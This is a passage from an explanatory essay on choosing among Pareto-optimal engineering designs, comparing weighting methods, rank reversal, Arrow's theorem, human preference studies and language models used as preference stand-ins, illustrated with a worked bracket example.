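The study does not test whether the weights match those of real patients, doctors or managers, and Boresta and colleagues propose that comparison as the next step. It also covers only one family of fairly small models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the emergency-department tests. Larger models might do better. Going from 9 to 27 billion parameters removed the errors on easy questions, but a strong preference for the first option remained.

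### What defenders can reply

Defenders of automated preferences can treat these results as engineering problems. The most obvious change is to replace discussion with averaging, which preserved all 12 role differences. That result was guaranteed, because moving every rating the same fraction of the way to the average keeps the ratings in order. Averaging also reduces random errors, but not a bias that all the answers share. A plain average gives patients, doctors and schedulers equal weight, which is itself a decision about whose preferences count.

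A simple remedy for order effects is to ask every question in both orders and accept only answers that agree. This prevents position from deciding the result, but it can leave few usable answers. The smaller model would keep 19% of its answers in the physician role, and the larger model 61% in the operations role. Random order, as in LISTEN-T's batches, stops position from favouring any particular item but makes the winner depend more on chance.

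Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, may help more. Boresta and colleagues cite an earlier framework in which standard models matched expert ratings only moderately well, while fine-tuned open models came close to expert level. But people have to provide the training examples, so they still supply the preferences, only earlier and for many decisions at once. This could work well for a company that chooses similar brackets every week, but less well for a new product.

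The last reply is to audit the stand-in before using it. Reversing the order of options and adding a few easy questions takes little work, and ten such questions were enough to reveal errors in every role the 9-billion-parameter model played. Ordinary software can also reject any blade whose stress exceeds the strength of its material, even if a language model recommends it. However, these checks can't establish that a consistent stand-in's choices match the buyer's preferences. A model that always valued a kilogram at $1,000 would pass every test of order, repetition and dominance, and would choose the $900 bracket for a family car.

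## Are preferences fixed in advance more objective?

A design that a formula selects using weights agreed beforehand looks more impartial than one an engineer picks on a screen. Calling the formula's choice "objective", in the everyday sense rather than the engineering sense of a measured goal, could mean any of three things. The choice might be free of value judgements and follow from facts about the designs alone. It might be repeatable, so that anyone with the same inputs gets the same design. Or it might be protected from favouritism, because whoever set the criteria did not yet know which design would win.

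Stating preferences first can make a choice repeatable and protect it from favoritism. Suppose a company announces, before asking for bids, that it values each kilogram saved at $200. It then receives bids for brackets A to E, and C has the lowest cost + 200 × mass, at $1,000. The maker of B can redo the calculation and see that B lost by $40. An engineer who favors B's maker cannot quietly decide afterwards that weight matters more.

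The protection weakens if people can guess the results. An engineer who knows that a favoured supplier makes light brackets can argue for $400 per kilogram before any bid arrives. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, point out that no deterministic rule for combining people's preferences is fully immune to misreporting, and that members of a small design team may know each other's preferences well enough to try it. They add that nobody has demonstrated such misreporting in design teams, although there is evidence of it in trial juries.

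The $200 is not a fact about the brackets, however carefully the company fixes it. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, recalls that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn held a similar view of science. Two scientists can agree that a good theory should be accurate and simple, yet choose different theories because they weigh the two criteria differently. Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Several engineering methods are nevertheless meant to provide something close to one for choosing between designs.

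### Equal weights still set a price

Giving mass and cost equal weights is the simplest way to avoid favouring either, but it still sets a price per kilogram, and that price depends on how the figures are rescaled. With range normalisation, as in the earlier weighted sum, it is $175. Dividing every figure by the best value in its column instead treats 2 kg as equivalent to $200, or $100 per kilogram.

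| Rescaling | Brackets listed | Implied price of a kilogram | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By range | A to E | $175 | C |
| By best value | A to E | $100 | D |
| By column total | A to E | $134 | C |
| By range | A to D | $310 | B |
| By best value | A to D | $140 | C |

The table of masses and costs gives no reason to prefer one rescaling over another. A more serious problem appears in the last two rows, where removing E changes the winner even though E never won, just as removing A did earlier. Specialists call it rank reversal when two designs swap places because another design was added to or removed from the list.

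Rank reversal also makes favouritism possible again. Under range normalisation, C's maker could beat B by persuading someone to submit a heavy $200 bracket that nobody will buy. The company would have fixed its weights before seeing the bids, as it should, but it would not have fixed the dollar value of a kilogram. The same is true if a language model sets the weights.

### Knee points

A knee point is a design at a bend in the front, where a small improvement on one objective would make another much worse. The "balanced" tailgate was one. Because a knee point is defined only by the shape of the front, identifying one seems to require no preferences.

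Chiu, Yen and Juan (2017), in *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, select the design with the smallest value of

Σ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − lowest value of *f*ᵢ ) / *r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the range of objective *i* on the front. They present this as requiring no prior information from the decision-maker. As they themselves show, it is equivalent to a weighted sum, and the formula is the equal-weight sum with range normalisation. It therefore picks C from the five brackets and B from the first four.

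Their justification is based on comparing designs in pairs. Moving from C to B improves mass by 15% of its range and worsens cost by 23%, a net change of −8%, so C is better. Without E, the ranges are narrower, and the same move improves mass by 30% and worsens cost by 26%, so B is better, even though the two brackets and the $160 difference between them have not changed. The value judgement is the assumption that 1% of the range in mass is worth 1% of the range in cost.

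Another common definition picks the design farthest from the straight line joining the two ends of the front. With two objectives, this gives the same answers as the formula above, but with more objectives it can fail. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, applied it to the control of a heating and ventilation system with three objectives. The end points were so extreme that the rule implied negative weights on two of the objectives, which rewarded making them worse, and it returned a dominated point. They repaired the rule by cutting off the parts of the front where trade-off rates exceed a limit, which left only 186 of 1,520 sampled points. The repaired rule gave a sensible compromise, but its user now has to choose that limit.

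*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente, 2026) reports that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted. One definition it describes picks the design that is selected by the most sets of weights. After range normalisation, B is selected for 22.5% of the possible weights on mass, D for 22.1% and C for 19.7%, so B is the knee under this definition.

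Giovannelli and colleagues propose defining the knee as the design at which the largest local trade-off rate is as small as possible. On a smooth front with two objectives, this is roughly where improving one objective by one unit worsens the other by one unit. Measuring mass in grams instead of kilograms would therefore move the knee, unless someone had first put the objectives on a common scale.

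### TOPSIS

TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, scores each design by its distance from two imaginary ones. The ideal design combines the best value on every objective, and the anti-ideal design combines the worst. If *d*⁺ is a design's distance from the ideal and *d*⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal, both measured after rescaling and weighting, its score is

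*d*⁻ / ( *d*⁺ + *d*⁻ ).

The ideal bracket would weigh 2 kg and cost $200, and the anti-ideal one would weigh 6 kg and cost $900. With range normalisation and equal weights, C is 0.38 from the ideal and 1.04 from the anti-ideal, so its score is 0.73.

| Bracket | Score with E listed | Score without E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.66 | **0.66** |
| C | **0.73** | 0.64 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.50 |
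| E | 0.50 | – |

Without E, the anti-ideal bracket weighs only 4 kg, so C no longer looks light by comparison and B overtakes it.

In this version of TOPSIS, the heaviest and lightest brackets always score 0.50, and any bracket below the straight line between them scores more, so neither can win. But on Ashby's figures for the value of a kilogram, a family-car maker should buy E and a spacecraft builder should buy A. Using this method means preferring the middle of the list, and that preference is wrong for both buyers.

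### Entropy weights

Some methods calculate the weights from the designs themselves, and engineers often call the results "objective weights". The most common version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide each bracket's mass by the total mass of all the brackets, which gives five shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. Do the same for cost.
2. For each objective, calculate the entropy *e* = −( Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ) / ln *n*, where *n* is the number of designs. If all the designs had the same value, *e* would be 1.
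3. Give each objective a weight proportional to 1 − *e*.

The entropy is 0.951 for mass and 0.917 for cost, so mass gets a weight of about 0.37 and cost about 0.63. With range normalisation, these weights imply a price of about $104 per kilogram and select D.

Cost gets the larger weight because the most expensive bracket costs 4.5 times as much as the cheapest, while the heaviest weighs only three times as much as the lightest. These ratios don't measure how much anyone gains from a lighter bracket, so the weights would be the same for a spacecraft and a family car.

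They are not even a stable measure of the differences between the brackets. Suppose that fitting any of the five costs an extra $1,000. The differences in cost stay the same, so a buyer with a fixed price per kilogram has no reason to choose differently. But the costs are now nearly equal relative to the new totals, so the weight on mass jumps to 0.85, the implied price rises to about $1,000 per kilogram, and the method selects A instead of D.

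Its defenders can rightly say that an objective on which all the designs are equal should not influence the choice, but such an objective has no influence anyway, because it adds the same amount to every total.

### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a person supplies the weights in a form that can be checked, by comparing the objectives in pairs on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). In *Ranking and sorting the Pareto front in optimal shell structure design* (Vatandoost, Golabchi and colleagues, 2026), the software enters the answers in a square table, multiplies the *n* entries in each row, takes the *n*th root and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a buyer rates mass as moderately more important than cost, which counts as 3, the weights are 0.75 for mass and 0.25 for cost. With range normalisation, the same answer means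 $525 per kilogram if E is on the list and $930 if it isn't.

With three or more objectives, the answers can contradict each other. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio,

( λ − *n* ) / ( *n* − 1 ) ÷ *RI*,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table (it equals *n* when the answers fit together perfectly) and *RI* is the average inconsistency of randomly filled tables. The usual limit is 10%.

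Vatandoost and colleagues applied AHP to 50 Pareto-optimal designs for a thin concrete roof, based on Heinz Isler's 1977 open-air theatre in Germany. The three objectives were to minimise mass, maximum deflection and change in elastic energy. The judgements gave deflection 81% of the weight and passed the consistency check at 9.5%. The highest-scoring roof was 17% lighter than Isler's but deflected 55% more.

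The score adds up quantities that should be small, so the best design has the lowest score. That roof was 6% lighter than Isler's and deflected 23% less. In a second case with nine objectives, Vatandoost and colleagues noticed that almost the heaviest roof ranked first even though the judgements favoured low weight, and they advised taking the bottom of the ranking instead. The consistency check cannot catch this kind of mistake because it covers only the judgements.

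It can also be satisfied by contradicting what the person wants. In another example, a user rates deflection as extremely more important than mass, mass as very strongly more important than elastic energy, and deflection and elastic energy as equal. The ratio is 256%. The paper's "quick fix" reverses the user's strongest judgement, making mass extremely more important than deflection, and this lowers the ratio to 1.2%.

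Vatandoost and colleagues also tried three kinds of rescaling with two sets of judgements. With one set, each rescaling gave a different lowest-scoring roof. They acknowledge this sensitivity but still conclude that the method avoids introducing bias, because they argue that every Pareto-optimal design is superior to designs off the front. The brackets show why that doesn't follow. B and C dominate F, which weighs 3.2 kg and costs $600, but A and E don't. A buyer who values a kilogram at $200 would prefer F to both A and E, even though A and E are Pareto-optimal.

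### Several respectable rules, three different brackets

The methods can now be compared on the same data. The last row is for a rule that multiplies mass by cost and picks the design with the smallest product.

| Rule | Choice from A to E | Choice from A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, rescaled by range (Chiu and colleagues' knee) | C | B |
| Equal weights, rescaled by best value | D | C |
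| Knee that wins for the most weights | B | D |
| TOPSIS, equal weights, rescaled by range | C | B |
| Entropy weights, rescaled by range | D | D |
| Mass × cost | D | D |

An analyst can apply any of these rules without asking the buyer what a kilogram is worth. One who wanted B, C or D could find a published method that selects it.

Such disagreements are an old problem. Triantaphyllou and Mann (1989), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Multi-Dimentional Decision-Making Methods*, compared the weighted sum, a weighted product and two versions of AHP on simulated problems. They tested whether a method meant to handle several units of measurement still gives the right answer when there is only one, and whether the best option stays best when a worse option replaces one of the others. They called the result a decision-making paradox, because choosing the best method by two tests is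 itself a decision with two criteria and so needs one of the methods being compared.

In *Multi-attribute decision making*, Zanakis, Solomon and colleagues (1998) ran a larger simulation with eight methods. The rankings differed more between methods when there were many options, which is a problem for anyone choosing from a front of several hundred designs. Weighted sums and weighted products were the least prone to rank reversal, followed by TOPSIS, then the versions of AHP, and finally ELECTRE, a method that builds a ranking from pairwise comparisons. However, the weighted sum's good result depends on how the ratings are scaled. If the ratings are fixed, removing one option can't reverse the order of two others. Reversals can happen when the software recalculates the scale from the options on the list, as it did for the brackets.

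### Does Arrow's theorem apply to design criteria?

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether these troubles have a deeper cause. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters who each rank three or more options. No rule for combining their rankings into one can always meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

- The rule can handle any rankings the voters submit.
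- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.

Applying the theorem to design means treating objectives as voters. The brackets rank from A to E on mass and in the reverse order on cost. These rankings alone give little basis for choosing a bracket. A Borda count, which gives from 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, gives every bracket a total of 4.

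Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, trace the dispute over whether Arrow's theorem applies to engineering design. George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem makes popular engineering methods logically inconsistent, because the combined satisfaction of a group of customers does not exist. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies only indirectly, because engineers combine criteria and explicitly compare degrees of preference, whereas Arrow's voters only submit rankings. The philosopher Maarten Franssen objected in 2005 that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes, so the theorem applies to both.

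Scott and Antonsson also argued that engineering criteria are usually orderly: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Orderly preferences can escape the theorem. Gaertner answers with an example of four designs, *a* to *d*, of increasing power. Weight ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, power-to-weight ratio ranks them *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*, and cost ranks them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Each ranking is ordinary, but two of the three criteria put *a* above *b*, two put *b* above *d*, and two put *d* above *a*, so following the majority of criteria produces a cycle.

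Jacobs and colleagues think the two sides are partly addressing different problems because they assume different information. In the mathematical results they collect, comparability removes the impossibility, but finer measurement alone doesn't generally do so. Comparability here means some relationship between the scales that lets a gain on one be weighed against a loss on another. They warn that normalisation cannot supply this relationship, because it only moves the question of comparability into the normalisation procedure.

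For the brackets, a stated price of $200 per kilogram supplies the missing comparison, and cost + 200 × mass then meets Arrow's conditions. It ranks any two brackets by their own figures, it never puts a dominated bracket above one that dominates it, and neither mass nor cost always decides the order. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sound a priori choice, provided the price isn't derived from the list of designs. Jacobs and colleagues note an exception to the theorem for quantities that are always positive and have a true zero, such as mass and cost, which is why the product rule in the table gave D both times. That rule still contains a value judgement, since it treats a 1% cut in mass as worth a 1% cut in cost.

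Opinions differ on how much rank reversal matters in practice. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, accept that the Borda count breaks Arrow's third condition but doubt that this does as much damage in practice as in theory. According to McComb and colleagues, Dym, Wood and Scott found that the failures rarely affect the top-ranked options. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Engineering Design* (2014) distinguishes Arrow's condition from a similar one from the economist Amartya Sen, and argues that breaking Arrow's is not in itself irrational. Sen's condition is that the best option on a long list should still be the best on any shorter list that includes it. Range normalisation breaks Sen's condition when C loses first place after E is removed.

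McComb and colleagues take a middle position. They think the theorem matters early in a project, while team members still disagree about the criteria, and stops mattering once the team agrees on criteria and a scale for measuring them. But engineers who agree to judge brackets by mass and cost may still weigh the two differently, with one valuing a kilogram saved at $100 and another at $500.

### Reasons found afterwards

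An a posteriori choice also involves value judgements, and it has less protection from favouritism. Someone who wants B can say that a kilogram is worth $400, and someone who wants A can say $1,000. Every bracket from A to E has a range of prices that justifies it, so people can always find a respectable reason for the one they favour, and they may believe it themselves.

A person choosing from the front can see the judgement they are making. They know that B costs $160 more than C and weighs 0.6 kg less, and they have to decide whether the weight saving is worth the money. A team that accepts equal weights for the objectives makes the same decision without knowing it. If the team also chooses the rescaling or the formula after seeing the front, it has as much freedom to favour a design as the person does, but the result looks more technical.

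Timing therefore matters more than whether the company uses a formula. A rule for selecting from a finished front can be as repeatable and well protected as an a priori method if the company fixes every part of it beforehand, including the weights, the rescaling and the rule for which designs may enter the list.

### Making the choice checkable

The simplest way to prevent rank reversal is to state the price in ordinary units. A buyer who commits to $200 per kilogram gets C whether or not E is on the list. If an objective has no natural price, the team can at least fix the two ends of its scale before the run, so later designs can't change it.

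Sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see when the answer changes, shows how much the result depends on the judgement. C remains the best bracket even if the price of $175 falls by as much as 31% or rises by as much as 52%. At $100 the best bracket is D, but a rise of more than 20% changes the choice. The analysis also shows when the exact price doesn't matter. For a family car, any price in Ashby's range gives the same bracket, but for an aircraft the choice depends on where in his range the price falls. Varying the price is more informative than trying a second formula, because two formulas can agree merely by sharing an assumption, as TOPSIS and the range-based sum do.

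Written reasons help with choices made after seeing the front. Before looking, the decision-maker notes a rough price per kilogram and any firm limits. Afterwards, they record which design they chose, which neighbour they rejected and what the swap cost. Someone who wrote down $200 per kilogram and then chose B has to explain why the last 0.6 kg was worth $267 per kilogram. They may have a good reason, since people learn from seeing what is available, and they are free to depart from the note. A colleague can also remove the suppliers' names from the list before the decision-maker sees it, which prevents some favouritism without restricting anyone's judgement.

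A record can't prove that the stated reason for a decision was the real one, but it lets others compare decisions. For example, an engineer who accepts a cost of $267 per kilogram saved for one supplier's bracket but rejects $150 per kilogram saved for a competitor's hinge on the same vehicle would need to explain the difference.

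## Do people know what they want, and do they choose well?

An engineer who writes down $200 per kilogram and then picks bracket B from the front has put two different values on a kilogram. A priori methods use the first value, which assumes that people know their preferences before they see any designs. The case for letting a person choose from the front assumes instead that people choose well once they see what is available, and either assumption can be wrong.

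### Asking differently can change the answer

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people often construct a preference when asked for it, and the way they are asked affects the result. These experiments contradict the traditional assumption in economics that people already have a complete ranking of their options and that a question merely reveals it.

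Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students 12 pairs of bets. Some bets appeared in two pairs, so the published results cover six pairs with no bets in common. In one of these pairs, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

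The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers a bet should also ask more for it, but across the six pairs, 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students had rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they were not simply indifferent.

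People who name a price probably start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, while people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet three times out of three, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

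Slovic also describes an experiment that is closer to a design trade-off. People considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Of those who chose between them, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh one quantity against another.

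Suppose a bracket buyer says that B would be as good as C if it cost $500. This implies that the buyer values each kilogram saved at $167. Since B actually costs $560, an a priori method would return C. But the same buyer might choose B when comparing the two side by side, because light weight is the main reason for buying a new bracket. A priori and a posteriori methods can therefore give the same person different brackets, and there is no better reason to treat one as the buyer's true preference than the other. The a posteriori choice will tend to favour whichever objective seems most important.

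One advantage of stated prices is that the context of a decision affects them less than it affects choices, according to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*. When people pick from a list, an option they don't want can therefore change how they judge the others, which is a form of rank reversal.

Some preferences are more stable than this. An airline that has calculated what a kilogram costs in fuel doesn't need to construct a price for weight. Slovic reports that preference reversals persisted through several attempts by economists to remove them with better incentives and clearer instructions, but disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An engineer who buys similar brackets every month and sees what each saved kilogram was worth may well develop a steady price, but a client who commissions only one office building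 has no chance to learn this way.

### The first number and the first design

Anchoring affects both weights and interactive searches. *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (Rezaei, 2020) tested two standard ways of asking for weights. In SMART, a person gives the least important objective a low score and rates the others upwards from there. In Swing, the person gives the most valuable improvement 100 points and rates the others downwards. Rezaei found anchoring in both methods among a sample of university students. Someone who fills in such a form before an optimisation run may therefore produce weights that partly reflect the form's starting number.

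In an interactive search, the anchor is usually the first design on the screen. Buchanan and Corner (1997) examined this bias in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, using two methods on a problem with three objectives. One method, a free search, lets people move between designs as they like. The other, by Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius, asks people whether they would accept particular trade-offs. A buyer who starts at C and searches freely may look only at nearby designs, while well-chosen questions could lead the same buyer further away. A simple precaution is to restart the search from a very different design and check whether the person ends up in the same place.

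### How engineers trade off objectives

Goldstein, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering Generative Design Rationale in the Undergraduate Classroom*, gave 19 engineering students five computer-generated brackets for hanging a bicycle on a wall. The brief asked for a lightweight bracket, and the students picked the one they thought was the best starting point for further design. The safety factor in the table is the load at which a part fails divided by the load it is designed to carry.

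| Bracket | Material | Relative cost | Mass (kg) | Safety factor | Largest displacement (mm) | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stainless steel | 6.60 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | Aluminium | 3.14 | 1.5 | 43.5 | 0.03 | 7 |
| 3 | ABS plastic | 1.01 | 0.6 | 8 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 4 | ABS plastic | 1.00 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 | Aluminium | 2.60 | 1.5 | 102 | 0.05 | 8 |

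Fifteen students chose an aluminium bracket that weighed two and a half times as much as the plastic ones and cost more than two and a half times as much. Nine of them ranked the safety factor as the most important property, but a bicycle bracket gains little from being able to carry 102 times its load when a cheaper, lighter one can carry eight times its load. Some students may have distrusted plastic or wanted a strong starting point from which to remove material. Their explanations were almost all logical rather than emotional or intuitive, but people can evidently explain a choice logically without having considered how much strength is enough.

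Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, ran a larger test with 90 participants, mostly engineering students. Each participant saw 30 pairs of jet-engine brackets and picked the better one in each pair. Thirty-three participants judged the brackets on mass and displacement under load, and the other 57 also had to consider printing time.

The researchers decided which bracket was better by sorting 381 designs into ranks, as NSGA-II does. The screen also showed a suggestion, said to come from an optimisation model, with a warning that it might be wrong. In fact, the researchers had arranged for 15 suggestions to point to the better bracket and six to the worse one. The other nine were random picks between brackets of equal rank. The table gives the median for each group. A range means that the three-objective group was split into people who saw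 an example to explain each suggestion and people who did not.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better bracket overall | 76% | 75–76% |
| Chose it when the suggestion was right | 73% | 73–76% |
| Chose it when the suggestion was wrong | 83% | 67–83% |
| Followed a random suggestion | 78% | 44–45% |

The suggestions were right 71% of the time, so people did slightly better than if they had always followed them. They would have done even better if they had accepted more of the correct suggestions. The explanatory examples had no clear effect.

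Some of the apparent mistakes may have been differences in priorities. A design with a better rank doesn't necessarily dominate one with a worse rank, just as bracket A doesn't dominate F. Nandy and colleagues kept the ranks in these pairs at least four apart, but participants still tended to reject a "better" bracket if it was lighter and bent more. Several explained that strength matters most in an aircraft, but the ranking treated the objectives equally.

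The random suggestions are more relevant to choosing from a front, because neither bracket in those pairs was better by the researchers' ranking. With two objectives, people usually accepted the suggestion, which is a form of automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine). Nandy and colleagues think two numbers may have given people too little information to choose, so they followed the suggestion. People with three objectives didn't tend to do this, and many described their own order of priorities. However, the two groups took part more than two years apart, so the extra objective may not be the only reason for the difference. A design tool that highlights one of several Pareto-optimal designs could determine the user's choice even if it picked that design at random.

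### Searching is harder than choosing

*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) compared people with an optimiser at searching for good designs. Forty novice designers worked on a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. They could vary four settings, including how far the virtual hand moves ahead of the real one and how strongly the controller vibrates. The two objectives were the time needed to touch a target and how far the hand overshot it.

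Half of the designers adjusted the settings themselves for up to an hour. The others tested 40 designs chosen by a Bayesian optimiser, a program that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to select the next design. They then picked three of the Pareto-optimal designs.

| | Designer-led | Optimiser-led |
|---|---|---|
| Time to touch a target (milliseconds) | 1,120 | 1,185 |
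| Overshoot (cm) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Designs fully tested | 12.5 | 40 |
| Length of session (minutes) | 52 | 78 |

The difference in overshoot was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. Designers who worked alone tried nearly seven times as many designs but covered less of the range of possible settings, because many of their trials were small adjustments. Six of them described getting stuck in this way. One also admitted working more on speed than accuracy, which may explain part of the result.

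The set-up somewhat favoured the optimiser, since the group using it spent 50% longer on the task and ran three times as many full tests. Designers in that group reported less mental effort, but also much less control over the process and less ownership of the result. They were no less satisfied with the final designs. They made the final choice, but they were picking three designs from an average of only 3.3 that the optimiser had left them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for delegating the search for designs, but it provides little evidence about delegating the choice among them.

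*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to give designers back some control. Eighteen people with experience related to interface design adjusted three web applications, each with two objectives and five settings, such as text size and icon transparency. Every participant worked once alone, once with an optimiser in charge and once with a cooperative system. In the cooperative system, the optimiser proposed eight candidates at a time and a language model picked the one that best fitted the participant's typed request.

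Putting the optimiser in charge produced significantly better trade-offs than either alternative. The cooperative system did not do significantly better than people working alone (adjusted p = 0.07), but it gave them about as much sense of control, and 12 of the 18 preferred it. The comparison favours the optimiser because the tests used formulas instead of real users, so a designer's knowledge of how people read a web page could not affect the scores.

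### Hidden criteria

A hidden criterion is a goal that a person applies when choosing a design, even though nobody included it in the model. Appearance is the most common example. Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools*, interviewed six architects, industrial designers and mechanical engineers who use generative design tools. All six considered appearance, although they had no direct way to enter it in their software. One explained that nobody mentions a product's looks in engineering reviews, but clients notice them once the product is installed.

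People can consider qualities that a program leaves out, which is a strong argument for human choice. If a product has to look good, a program that compares only mass and cost is solving the wrong problem. The participants in the jet-engine experiment also considered things the ranking left out, such as how stress was distributed through the bracket and, in some cases, how easy the bracket would be to make.

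But people can use the same freedom to prefer whatever looks familiar. One of Saadi and Yang's designers described making parts fatter and squarer so that they looked more resistant, "even if it's not". Such a shape misleads a client who chooses the part for its strength.

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested how pictures affect people's choice of design. They asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to choose AI-generated drones for three jobs, such as carrying at least 10 kg of equipment to monitor wildfires. The lists for these jobs had 2, 8 and 16 drones. Each student made every choice from 3D pictures, from performance figures, and from both together.

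People picked the "best" drone most often when they saw only the numbers, without pictures. When choosing between two drones, 155 people picked an odd-looking one from the numbers alone, but 55 of them switched to the more conventional one once pictures were added. With longer lists, pictures also moved people towards symmetrical drones with all their propellers on one level.

The scores are open to question. Xu and colleagues used TOPSIS to identify the best drone, giving equal weight to hover time, cost and two measures of lift. Other weightings are possible, and the figures didn't cover steadiness in crosswinds, which was also part of the wildfire brief. The list of two drones is clearer evidence, because one participant noted that the odd drone "outperforms B in every metric".

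Some of the participants' reasons for rejecting odd drones were better than others. Some expected an asymmetrical drone to need specialised parts and be harder to repair, or a symmetrical one to be easier to manufacture. These concerns were sensible, and the figures didn't cover them. Another participant ruled out asymmetrical drones because symmetry seemed important for hover time, but the simulator had already calculated hover time. Someone else doubted that the drone with the best statistics would work in real life, which could be prejudice against an unfamiliar shape or justified distrust of a simulation.

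Asking people why they prefer a design helps to tell these cases apart. If the reason is ease of repair, the team can estimate repair times for both drones and add them to the objectives. If the reason concerns something the software has already calculated, they can compare the person's guess with the figure. If a design looks wrong, they can build it or simulate it more carefully before rejecting it. Nobody will be able to measure some preferences, and a client is entitled to dislike a shape, but the team can record that dislike as a matter of taste so that nobody mistakes it for a judgement about strength.

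Delegating the measured goals to a tool can also free people's attention for the others. Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024), in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives*, gave 34 participants a task with both measured and unmeasured goals. Their designs varied more in appearance and covered a wider range of objective values when they used a generative tool. Participants also said that leaving the measured goal to the tool let them concentrate on the others. The added variety gives someone who cares about looks more to choose from, though it doesn't mean that the final designs were better.

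### What to improve and what to delegate

Several of these weaknesses come more from the tool than from its user. Xu and colleagues recommend letting people work with the numbers before they see the pictures. Someone who changes their mind after seeing the pictures then knows that appearance was the cause and can say whether it should matter. A tool can also avoid highlighting a favourite among designs that the model can't rank.

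The right number of options to show people is less clear. Xu and colleagues found that people scored lower on the lists of 8 and 16 drones than on the list of 2, and they suggest a limit of around seven, based on memory research. But the lists came with different jobs, and a random guess between two drones is right half the time. In *Generative Design Solution Space Parsing* (Botyarov and Gallegos, 2025), 49 people reviewed sets of designs that the software had reduced by clustering. Mental workload was lower with 50 to 100 designs, provided that the clustering considered all the variables. That is far more than seven, although a lower workload doesn't guarantee a good choice.

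When people's preferences depend on how they are asked, the best remedy may be to ask in more than one way. A buyer can state a price per kilogram, then choose between B and C, and try to explain any disagreement between the two answers. Slovic quotes an earlier paper he co-wrote, which advises people who ask such questions to act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The buyer is building a preference they can defend, and any disagreement shows where it needs more work. Preferences may also become clearer during a search, which is why *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (Cortellessa, Diaz-Pace and colleagues, 2023) argues for letting designers redirect an optimiser after seeing its intermediate results. The 14 participants in its user study found the interactive features useful, but that doesn't establish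 that their preferences had improved.

The evidence for delegating to automation is strongest for searching for designs and removing dominated ones, because people tend to explore too little and can reject a better design for its looks. Removing a design is only safe if the objectives include everything that matters. The final choice is also a good candidate for automation when all the goals are measured and their relative value is stable. For example, a car maker that buys hundreds of brackets and knows what a kilogram is worth does not benefit from an engineer anchoring on the first bracket or overvaluing its safety factor.

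Delegation helps much less when preferences are unsettled. A stand-in trained on the buyer's stated price would return C, while one trained on the buyer's choices would return B. Either stand-in would be more consistent than the buyer, but only because its developers had picked one way of asking. Stand-ins also have their own weaknesses, such as the language models' tendency to pick whichever option comes first. A buyer with unsettled preferences still has to work out what a lighter bracket is worth to them, and software can help most by making the comparison clear.

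## Are there trade-offs that no calculation can settle?

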